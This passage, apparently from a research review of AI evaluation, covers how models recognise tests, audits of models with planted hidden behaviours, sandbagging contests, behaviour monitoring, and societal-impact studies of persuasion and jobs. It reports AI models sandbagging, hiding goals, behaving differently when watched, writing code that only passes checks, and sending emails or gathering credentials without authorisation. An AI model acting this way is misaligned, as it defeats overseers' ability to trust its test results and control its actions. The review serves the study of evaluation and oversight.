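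Repeating the test adds little evidence if systems may recognise it. Suppose there is an even chance that hard-scenario systems recognise this kind of test and pass as often as safe systems do, and that otherwise they pass 20 percent of the time. One pass lowers the probability of the hard scenario to 0.13. Further passes cannot bring it below 0.11, because they count only against the possibility that hard-scenario systems don't recognise the test.

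### How often models recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is the newest broad measurement of how well models distinguish evaluations from real use. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models questions about them, such as whether an interaction served a genuine need or was built to test the model. The score is the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1.

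The scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three large developers scored higher than its predecessors. The newest models tested date from early 2026, so today's leading models may well do better.

The ranking of the models is unreliable. Li and colleagues found that when models judged real-use transcripts, about 11 percent of the variation in their answers came from which model had written the transcript. Conversations with Claude models looked more like real use to every judge. A poor choice of questions could also lower a model's score by as much as 0.08, more than the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

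Asking a model directly whether it is being tested should give an upper limit on what it would notice without being asked, provided that it answers honestly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the assumption of honesty, and a model with something to hide would also have a reason to hide that it recognised the test.

Other researchers have measured how often models mention, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that awareness of tests rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent in one experimental training run. Li and colleagues cite a larger rise, from 20 to 80 percent, that Anthropic found while training Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures count only what models put into words. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1 percent of the time, but they may still notice them.

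Recognition matters for safety only if it changes what a model does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a "moderate effect" of recognition on the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6, mainly on its willingness to help with harmful requests. So a recognition score of 0.89 does not mean that 89 percent of misaligned systems would pass. The score is also an average over many transcripts. A misaligned system needs only some real situations that it can't mistake for tests, as the example of the coding assistant that plants flaws showed, and an average doesn't show how common those situations are.

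### Audits of models with planted faults

Researchers can estimate how often a bad system passes testing by deliberately building one and asking people who don't know its fault to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored. Three of four teams of human auditors found the aim, which is encouraging, but the experiment covered only one model with one fault.

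For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

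With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which had a second AI model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58 percent. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Across all the tools, the success rate averaged 51 percent on the easiest group of models and 22 percent on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

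These miss rates can be used in Bayes' rule with the same invented 10 percent false-alarm rate. An audit that misses 42 percent of bad systems, as the best tool did, would lower the probability of the hard scenario from 0.20 to 0.10 if it found nothing. An audit that misses 78 percent would lower it only to 0.18. Nobody knows which group of planted models a naturally misaligned system would resemble. It could be harder to catch than any of them, because the narrow training used on the planted models may leave unusually clear traces inside them, as Sheshadri and colleagues note.

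A better auditor would probably have found more. But every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour and the agent knew this, so the success rates can't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model.

Anthropic reports better results from audits of its own models. An automated audit found 7 of 10 odd behaviours that researchers had written into a model's instructions. A person working with an AI agent identified all three models that colleagues had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag either of the two harmless ones. But nobody had trained those three models to avoid detection. Anthropic says researchers worked hard to make the fault difficult to find in only one of its major exercises, the 2025 audit by four teams. It had also not fully repeated the exercises on its most capable models, which are the most likely to defeat an audit.

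### Catching deliberate underperformance

Auditors have done worst at detecting sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged by doing worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had 160 person-hours to identify those two. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity.

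The auditors classified one model out of five correctly. They wrongly accused all three harmless models of sandbagging, which the opposing team had given distracting habits such as overusing double negatives, and they missed one of the two sandbaggers. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they got two out of five right. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time, so the result is consistent with guessing. But one team of auditors and five models are too few to reliably estimate how often sandbagging goes unnoticed.

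After training on a single correct example of how to answer the test questions, every sandbagging model performed at its full ability. Some harmless models also improved, so the auditors still couldn't tell which models had been sandbagging. This hardly matters for a capability evaluation, because testers can train a system on a few examples whether or not they suspect it of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this, but warn that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform without being trained to.

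Propensity evaluations have no equivalent remedy, because training a model to behave well on the test changes the tendency that testers are trying to measure.

### A large benchmark and its blind spots

Most propensity testing involves no planted faults. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models in 904 difficult scenarios covering 37 behaviours. In one scenario, a user who claims experience with start-ups presses the model to withdraw a sound criticism of a business plan. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each response from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a pass.

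Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed 90 percent of the scenarios and Mistral Large 3 passed 43 percent. On privacy protection, average scores ranged from 1.22 to a perfect 5. Differences this large are useful to people choosing a model and to developers looking for faults to fix. When models don't hide their faults, a benchmark like this can find them with little effort.

These results are much less informative about the hard scenario. Models scored close to the maximum on both sandbagging and evaluation awareness, averaging 4.83. Petrova and Burden suggest that current models may handle these situations well or that the test scenarios may be too easy. The models may also have recognised what the scenarios were for, and the scores can't distinguish this explanation from the other two.

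On the benchmark, models that behaved well in one way tended to behave well in others. One statistical factor accounted for 60 percent of the variation among models, and Petrova and Burden propose that future tests could use a few behaviours as a proxy for the rest. But sandbagging had the weakest positive link to this factor, and self-preservation had almost no link at all. A model's overall score is therefore a poor predictor of these two tendencies, which are among those that matter most if alignment is hard.

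The general factor also rose with capability, which accounted for about half of its variation across the 19 models with data on both. Developers of the most capable models may put more work into alignment. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter suggests a more worrying explanation for similar patterns, that more capable models are better at working out what evaluators want. Its evidence, which it acknowledges is weak, is a comparison of animal-welfare and logic-puzzle scores for only six models.

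People who checked the judge's scores agreed with them to within one point in 84 percent of the 50 cases, but agreed much less about which faults a response showed. People rated a sample of the scenarios as fairly realistic, but a model may still identify a scenario as a test even if it looks natural to a person. Petrova and Burden have not yet compared their scores with incidents in actual use, so it is unknown whether a model that passes 90 percent of the scenarios causes less trouble after release than one that passes 70 percent.

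### Making tests more realistic

The most obvious reply to the false-reassurance objection is to build tests that models can't recognise. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter criticises a benchmark question in which a traveller asks whether to choose an elephant trek or an elephant sanctuary. Almost everyone who discusses the two together online is an animal advocate, so the wording leads the model to the expected answer even if it never suspects a test. The newsletter recommends placing the moral choice inside a long conversation or a complicated task, where the model has to notice it unprompted, though it accepts that such tests cost considerably more.

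To make its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 more realistic, Anthropic gave the model the same instructions and tools that its staff use for programming, based some scenarios on sensitive work inside the company, and filtered out unrealistic messages. It says many of its tests are still recognisably unrealistic, and calls this the biggest challenge in its alignment assessments.

Testers can also start from real conversations and have the new model rewrite the replies. Li and colleagues found that the original model still affected how realistic these conversations seemed. Even after they had replaced the last nine messages, models rated conversations that had begun with a Claude model as more like real use than the others. They recommend that developers publish, with each test's results, a measure of how easily it can be recognised as a test. This would take little effort and would let readers give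 less weight to a pass on a test that is easy to recognise.

### Looking inside the model

Realism matters less if auditors can see whether a model has recognised the test. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes that auditors train a detector on the internal activity that governs a model's decisions. If the detector can tell tests from real use, the model has the information it would need to behave differently during tests, even if it has never done so. Judging by the recognition scores, most leading models would probably fail this audit, so it is better at showing which passed tests to distrust than which models are dangerous.

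When testing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed internal signals that could lead the model to believe it was in a test, and ran most of its important tests both with and without this change. A model that behaves much worse with the signals suppressed was probably passing because it recognised the test. Interpretability researchers also spent several weeks of working time looking for hidden goals. Anthropic thinks they would probably have found a goal that was active in many situations, but doesn't think they would have found one that appears only in situations they didn't study.

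Independent evidence for these methods is mixed. In Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable topics raised the agent's rate of finding a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. But better prompting revealed the same bias in 15 of 16 runs, and on the models most strongly trained not to confess, the internal tools made the agent slightly worse on average. Sometimes the agent had the evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. In the sandbagging contest, probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models but also flagged harmless ones.

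Anthropic hoped in 2023 that interpretability could tell the two extreme scenarios apart, but this has not happened yet. In its 2026 report, the company says it does not yet understand its models' internal states well enough for a definitive assessment. Outside evaluators are further behind because the companies with the most capable models generally don't let them inspect the internals.

### Comparing tests with behaviour in use

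If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its behaviour should get worse after release, at least where it is confident that the situation is real. Anthropic says its earlier models showed no major change of this kind between testing, internal use and public use. Problems that users encountered, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to write code that merely passed the checks, had generally appeared in testing too.

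This comparison is one of the best replies to the objection because it doesn't require anyone to fool the model, but someone does have to monitor how the model behaves in real use. For more than 90 percent of Anthropic's employees, an AI supervisor checks at least a tenth of the code changes Claude makes and the commands it runs for them. Each week the supervisor raises around 10,000 alarms, which other AI models filter and summarise, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 of the full transcripts. In trials, the supervisor caught 91 percent of 187 simulated attacks. Anthropic does not monitor how government customers use the versions it supplies for national security work.

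Early use has also revealed ordinary faults in Claude Opus 4.6. It sometimes sent emails without authorisation, and staff who tried it before release saw it collect login credentials too aggressively. A test unrelated to alignment found mildly worrying behaviour that the alignment tests had not predicted. These findings show that the planned tests had gaps, and they support spending on varied tests and on monitoring.

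A record of good behaviour in use cannot prove that a model is aligned. Anthropic accepts that a misaligned model could, in principle, keep behaving well for months after its release. It considers this very unlikely for current models, partly because its tests suggest that they are not yet good at evading oversight.

### Arguing from earlier models

Anthropic's remaining argument is that Claude Opus 4.6 probably had no dangerous goals because it differed only moderately in training and ability from Claude Opus 4.5, which appeared to have none. Thousands of people had used Opus 4.5, including for important work, and dozens of researchers had looked for signs of dangerous goals without finding any. This argument lowers the probability of danger before the tests begin (the prior in Bayes' rule), which helps when the tests themselves can't lower the probability much.

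Anthropic acknowledges that this argument works only if the earlier model was similar, not much less capable, and closely watched, and that it can't be used to declare all future models safe in advance. Small differences between models also add up. If each new model had a 3 percent chance of going wrong in a way nobody noticed, the chance of at least one such failure in ten models would be 26 percent. Larger jumps between models would weaken the argument faster.

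Anthropic concludes that Claude Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to have dangerous, consistent goals. It bases this on all its lines of evidence together and considers none sufficient alone. The strength of the combined evidence depends on whether each line can fail independently of the others. Suppose that each of three lines of evidence halves the odds of the hard scenario. If they are independent, they lower its probability from 0.20 to 0.03. If all three depend on the assumption that the model can't yet hide its aims, they count as one, and the probability falls only to 0.11. That assumption is reasonable for a model that still made mistakes with dates and deleted files by accident, but it becomes less reasonable as models become more capable. Testing another hundred scenarios of a familiar kind would do little to reduce reliance on it, so money for propensity evaluation is probably better spent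 on inspecting models' internals and monitoring their use.

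## Measuring effects on society from systems in use

An AI system can behave exactly as its developer intends and still do harm, because people choose what to use it for and employers choose what to do with the work it saves. Most of the danger that remains in the easy scenario comes from choices like these. It includes misuse, lost work and concentrated power, and testing the model alone can give only an early hint of it.

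Societal impact evaluations reveal little about how difficult alignment is, since a fall in hiring, for example, would look the same in an easy scenario as in a hard one. They are still useful in the harder scenarios, because the damage a misaligned system could do depends partly on how much work people let it do unsupervised and how easily it can persuade them. The relatively sceptical superforecasters also expected to learn most from evidence of concrete harm.

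### The case for testing systems in their setting

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) takes its argument from safety engineering. Engineers used to check each component of a system separately and add up the results. That worked for hazardous materials in a controlled process, but it fails when people and software interact freely, because an accident can happen without any component breaking.

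Weidinger and colleagues therefore propose three layers of evaluation. For misinformation, the first layer tests whether a system produces false statements. The second tests whether people who use it come to believe them, which depends on who they are and how the product labels its output. The third tests for effects on institutions, such as a loss of trust in the news media. An effect too small to detect in one person may show up only at this last layer, when millions of people use the system. Capability and propensity evaluations belong mostly to the first layer, and societal impact evaluations to the other two. Weidinger and colleagues found few tests at those two layers in 2023.

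*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) repeats the central point that context determines whether a capability causes harm. More recent studies have applied this idea using records of how people use AI, experiments on people, and payroll data.

### Usage records

Anthropic regularly publishes an Economic Index, which describes what people use its Claude models for. The conversations are private, so Anthropic has Claude answer a fixed list of questions about anonymised transcripts, such as how complex the task was, whether Claude succeeded, and whether the task was for work, education or personal use. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day rather than in one-week periods, and added a classifier that sorts what Claude produced into more than 30 categories.

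Explanations were the most common product, at 17 percent of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15 percent. Personal use rose from about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. That spike is a useful check on the method because the labels reflected an expected change, though it doesn't measure how often Claude mislabels a conversation.

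The most interesting figures for safety concern delegation. The classifier rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much Claude decided for itself. Ratings averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, than in its chat and office products, and about two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same task. A typical chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of discussion, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human instruction. If people are giving up supervision this readily, which a test of the model could not have revealed, a misaligned system would have more room to act.

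Usage records can't show what would have happened without AI. When a manager has Claude write a report, the transcript doesn't show whether she would otherwise have written it herself, hired somebody or gone without. Anthropic tried to fill part of this gap with a survey, linking the answers of about 9,700 respondents to their usage. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. The people who delegated most to Claude were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security.

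That optimism is weak evidence about workers in general. About 30 percent of the respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of American workers, and Anthropic left out anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period. Someone who had lost a job to AI and had no use for Claude would not have received the survey. Outsiders can analyse the totals Anthropic publishes but can't check the labels against the conversations, because Anthropic holds the transcripts.

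### An experiment on persuasion

Researchers can find out what would have happened otherwise by assigning people at random. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did this, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI model or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

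The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had good reason to try hard, since they chose the topics themselves, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
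| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Coaching the debaters, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, narrowed the AI's lead but did not eliminate it. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write messages as short as a debater's and at the same speed. Without that restriction, the AI wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with their 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell when their partner was making things up.

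In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

Random assignment lets the researchers attribute these differences to the persuaders with some confidence, but how much AI persuasion changes society is much less certain. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on those who replied had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero, and neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Measuring only on the first day would have overstated the AI's lasting effect almost sevenfold.

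The participants were also paid to have conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long. Some do talk to AI systems every day, though, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

The experiment is relevant to concentrated power as well as misuse. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that influence could go to the richest campaigns or, if every campaign can buy the same models, to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. An experiment can't measure how far this has gone, because that depends on who is running persuasion campaigns and how many people they reach. Much of that evidence is in the logs of developers and messaging platforms.

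The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work, does not allow the researchers to share most of the transcripts. The transcripts contain personal data, and anyone who had both them and the scores could train a more persuasive model. The team has published 24 example conversations and enough data to reproduce its results. Outsiders can check the statistics, but without the other transcripts it is harder for them to investigate why particular conversations were persuasive.

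### Payroll records and the 19 percent gap

Losing work to AI is harder to study by experiment, because researchers can't randomly assign AI to whole occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could plausibly help with.

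They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Since 0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81, the exposed group is 19 percent smaller than if it had kept pace with the others. The same calculation gave 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

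The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, since young workers have become less likely to leave exposed jobs. A government that tracked only layoffs would miss this, because employers can cut hiring without laying anyone off.

Several details suggest that AI contributed to the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's usage records to classify occupations by how people use Claude. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but showed no such pattern where people mostly work alongside it. The decline was steepest in the states that use Claude most, and the gap remained after the researchers excluded technology firms or computing jobs.

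Other details suggest caution, and the paper calls its results descriptive, not causal. Before any adjustment, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves that to 9 points, and the data can't distinguish between two explanations for the difference. If the pandemic damaged graduates' education, part of the 18-point drop has nothing to do with AI. But AI may be best at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach, and the adjustment would then remove some of the effect the researchers are looking for.

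ADP's clients may also be unusual. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey's figure is also compatible with no gap. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where a change in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses may explain part of the difference. The 19 percent figure is therefore reasonable evidence about white-collar work at larger firms but a poor estimate for the whole economy.

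### AI or remote work?

Remote work is the main rival explanation. Employers may be reluctant to hire beginners whom nobody will train in person, and AI can help with many of the jobs that people can do from home. Economists Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and employment weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports a similar finding from the New York Fed, and quotes the Harvard economist David Deming, who says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared.

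When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the payroll data, the 18-point decline shrank only to 15 points. They also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a falling share of young people among new employees. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, so the two studies may disagree because their data differ. Among jobs that people can't do from home, employment of young workers also grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI, which remote work alone can't easily explain.

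The timing of the decline doesn't settle its cause. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, but were back at their old relative position by November 2022. They have since fallen about 17 points below it. This counts against the idea that the decline is only the end of a pandemic boom, because a return to normal would have stopped in 2022. But remote work continued after 2022, so the timing doesn't rule it out as a cause.

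The two causes may be connected. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) finds that adopting remote work leads firms to invest more in generative AI skills. Exposure scores describe what AI could do in an occupation, and remote work may be a better guide to which employers adopted it. A statistical model that includes both could then attribute some of AI's effect to remote work.

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes a study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found that AI adoption was not the main cause of falling early-career employment in Denmark. In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, considers AI an unlikely cause in the United States because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, whose jobs are less exposed to AI. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap between more and less exposed jobs even in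 occupations with few graduates, which weakens that argument. On balance, AI has probably reduced some entry-level hiring, but nobody can yet say how much of the 19 percent it caused.

This uncertainty matters only for some decisions. A government that would pay for apprenticeships whatever the cause can act on the gap without knowing what produced it. A government choosing between a tax on automation and subsidies for in-person training of beginners needs to know the cause, because the wrong choice would cost money without fixing the hiring problem.

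### Results that arrive after the next model

All three methods describe models that developers have already released, so they can seldom inform the decision to release those models. Usage records are the fastest, but Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index described conversations from November 2025, just before the release of Claude Opus 4.5, so it was already one model out of date when it was published.

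The persuasion experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026, and the follow-up came in September. By then, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra had overtaken the models in the study. The delay matters less than it would if the study had found no effect, because newer models are unlikely to be worse persuaders. The result still works as a lower bound, at least for what a model can do when instructed to persuade.

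Payroll data reach researchers in about two months, but a trend takes much longer to become visible. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first documented the gap in August 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If time horizons double every four months, they double about eight times in that time. No one could attribute the gap to a particular model. A developer who waited for such evidence before changing a product would be responding to the effects of systems that few people still used.

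Results that arrive slowly can still guide laws, education and the conditions for using AI. They can also suggest specific safeguards. In the persuasion study, slowing and shortening the AI's messages removed its advantage over the debaters. A platform could impose similar limits on automated political messages, although a campaign using its own software could ignore them.

Better access to employment records would probably improve the evidence on jobs more than another exposure score would. ADP removes firms' names from its records, so the Stanford team could not match each firm's hiring to its use of AI. Ideally, the researchers would have frequent records covering every worker, with age and occupation. Governments already collect much of this information for tax, and could let researchers link it securely to records of AI use. Researchers could then compare employers that adopt AI with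 those that don't. The comparison would be imperfect because the two groups differ in other ways, but it would be a more direct test of whether AI explains changes in hiring than a guess about which occupations AI might affect.

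## How testing effort is divided among the three kinds

A funder who pays for better employment records has less money left for testing models for dangerous abilities or hidden aims. Several research teams have counted benchmarks or developers' reports. Their counts give some idea of where the effort goes now, but none covers all three kinds of evaluation or measures spending.

### What the counts show

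*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 benchmarks that five large developers commonly use, based on the developers' public documents. Twenty-one test knowledge or skill, from school mathematics to biosecurity. The other two are meant to test tendencies. TruthfulQA checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and BBQ checks for social bias. None of the 23 measures an effect on society.

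Their main count seems to show the opposite. They had an AI model match 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to the capabilities and propensities listed in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. On average, 61.6 percent of a benchmark's relevant questions fell under "tendency to hallucinate" and 31.2 percent under "lack of performance reliability", both of which the Code treats as propensities. But 59 percent of all the questions came from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects that most people would call a capability test. A wrong answer to a chemistry question can be classified as either ignorance or a tendency to make things up, so the balance between capability and propensity testing depends on the label chosen.

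The gaps in coverage depend less on how questions are labelled. No question in the six public benchmarks tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own, though developers and outside evaluators do test such abilities with their own tasks.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks but did not sort them into the three kinds. It found that 170 tested for risks the designers had defined in advance, usually with fixed prompts. Another 33 searched for new examples of familiar risks, and two looked for unforeseen risks. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished between more and less severe harm.

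*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides the widest count of testing for effects on society. The researchers scored 186 reports that developers released with their models, and 248 later sources, from 0 to 3 for how much detail they gave on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The comparison probably favors the outsiders, because the researchers found outside papers by searching for evaluations of these topics, but included developers' reports even if those covered none of them.

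The decline in reporting over time is harder to dismiss. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release, and reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. An employee at one developer told the researchers that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

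Even this count leaves out most of what a societal impact evaluation should measure. Reuel and colleagues excluded effects that appear only once people use a system, such as changes in trust, inequality or jobs. They also excluded reports by the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, which mostly cover other risks.

### What funders and institutes pay for

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) limited its 2025 grant call to capability evaluations. It asked for harder tests of AI agents, research on how capabilities grow and relate to one another, and better access for outside testers. The abilities it most wanted to test included AI research, cyberattacks, and winning in unfamiliar competitive environments.

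The funder did not strictly separate capabilities from propensities in its call for proposals. It listed scheming among the capabilities that could undermine human oversight, and it asked how easily someone could train a model to underperform without testers noticing. It also directed other proposals to separate calls on technical safety and governance, so the narrow scope of this call doesn't show that the funder neglected the other two kinds of testing.

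The call gives a range for individual grants but no total, and neither it nor the reviews give budgets for the British institute, METR or Apollo. The three organisations' published work suggests some specialisation. METR is best known for measuring time horizons and Apollo for testing deception, while the British institute has tested models before release and paid for the persuasion experiments. Counting publications wouldn't show how they divide their money, because one laboratory trial with volunteers can cost more than many sets of written questions.

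### Time, access and cost

*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that thorough, timely capability evaluation costs perhaps millions of dollars a year. Models that reason at length do better the more computing power they use, so measuring their best performance is expensive. But once a model has reached a given level of performance, the price of that performance falls between ninefold and 900-fold a year.

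At those rates, an ability that costs $10,000 to use today would cost between $11 and $1,100 in a year. Evaluators who can't afford the $10,000 run may therefore miss something that ordinary users will soon be able to do. Cottier was unsure whether prices would keep falling so fast, but even the slowest rate in his range leaves little time to prepare.

Testers are short of time and access as well as money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting days with a new model instead of weeks. Testers often share one connection to the model, and its use is capped, so they can't run large evaluations before release. Testers have an interest in asking for more time and money, but Open Philanthropy described rushed testing and limited access more than a year before the Axios report.

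Test material can be expensive too. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked to build a harder cybersecurity benchmark from serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the material for 20 tasks would cost $1 million to $2 million.

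Simple question sets take far less computing time. A comparison of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, described below, used about 1,050 hours of high-end AI chip time, equivalent to roughly six weeks on a single chip. The difference probably skews testing towards questions that testers already have and can run in an afternoon, and away from long agent tasks and realistic tests of behaviour.

A bigger budget won't help testers much if their main constraint is access. A tester with $5 million and three days of access may learn less than one with $1 million and three weeks. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give testers access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side".

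### Whether safety tests add anything new

A test adds little if existing scores already predict its result. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked safety benchmarks for this problem. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into one general capability score, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means they are exactly reversed. Higher scores on the safety benchmarks always mean safer behaviour.

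| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 |
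| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. Developers could improve their scores on these benchmarks just by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

The square of a test's correlation with the capability score gives a rough idea of how much the test repeats that score. The capability score accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the ETHICS ranking but less than half in the sycophancy ranking. It accounts for about 77 percent in the WMDP ranking, but that isn't a flaw in a test of dangerous knowledge. A developer applying a threshold also needs to know how much dangerous knowledge a model has, and a ranking can't show that.

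Ren and colleagues suggested that tests of moral knowledge measure capability while tests of moral behaviour measure something else. They based this on only three benchmarks and warned against relying on it without checking each new test. Their warning was sensible, because later findings have been less clear-cut.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same concept. More capable models tended to do worse on tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour. BBQ's accuracy score, often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases, correlated more strongly with reasoning than with other bias tests. Tests of refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) did measure something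 distinct, and models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

The scoring method also mattered, as benchmarks that used an AI judge agreed with one another more than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement doesn't necessarily mean the tests are bad, since "bias" may not be a single trait. Even so, a funder who pays for five tests of bias can't assume that their results will agree.

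Tests of agents have similar problems. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, reran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. R-Judge, one of the four, tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents at work. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on R-Judge's main score. Whether R-Judge tracked capability depended on the scoring method. The correlation with MMLU was 0.71 for balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model recognised.

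Three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. The small model Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and last at recognising safe records on R-Judge. An agent can look safe on AgentHarm because it refuses the task or because it isn't good enough to finish it. Wang and colleagues expected the rankings to disagree because the benchmarks test different behaviour. But a developer who picks a model by one benchmark's "safety score" could easily pick a different model using another benchmark.

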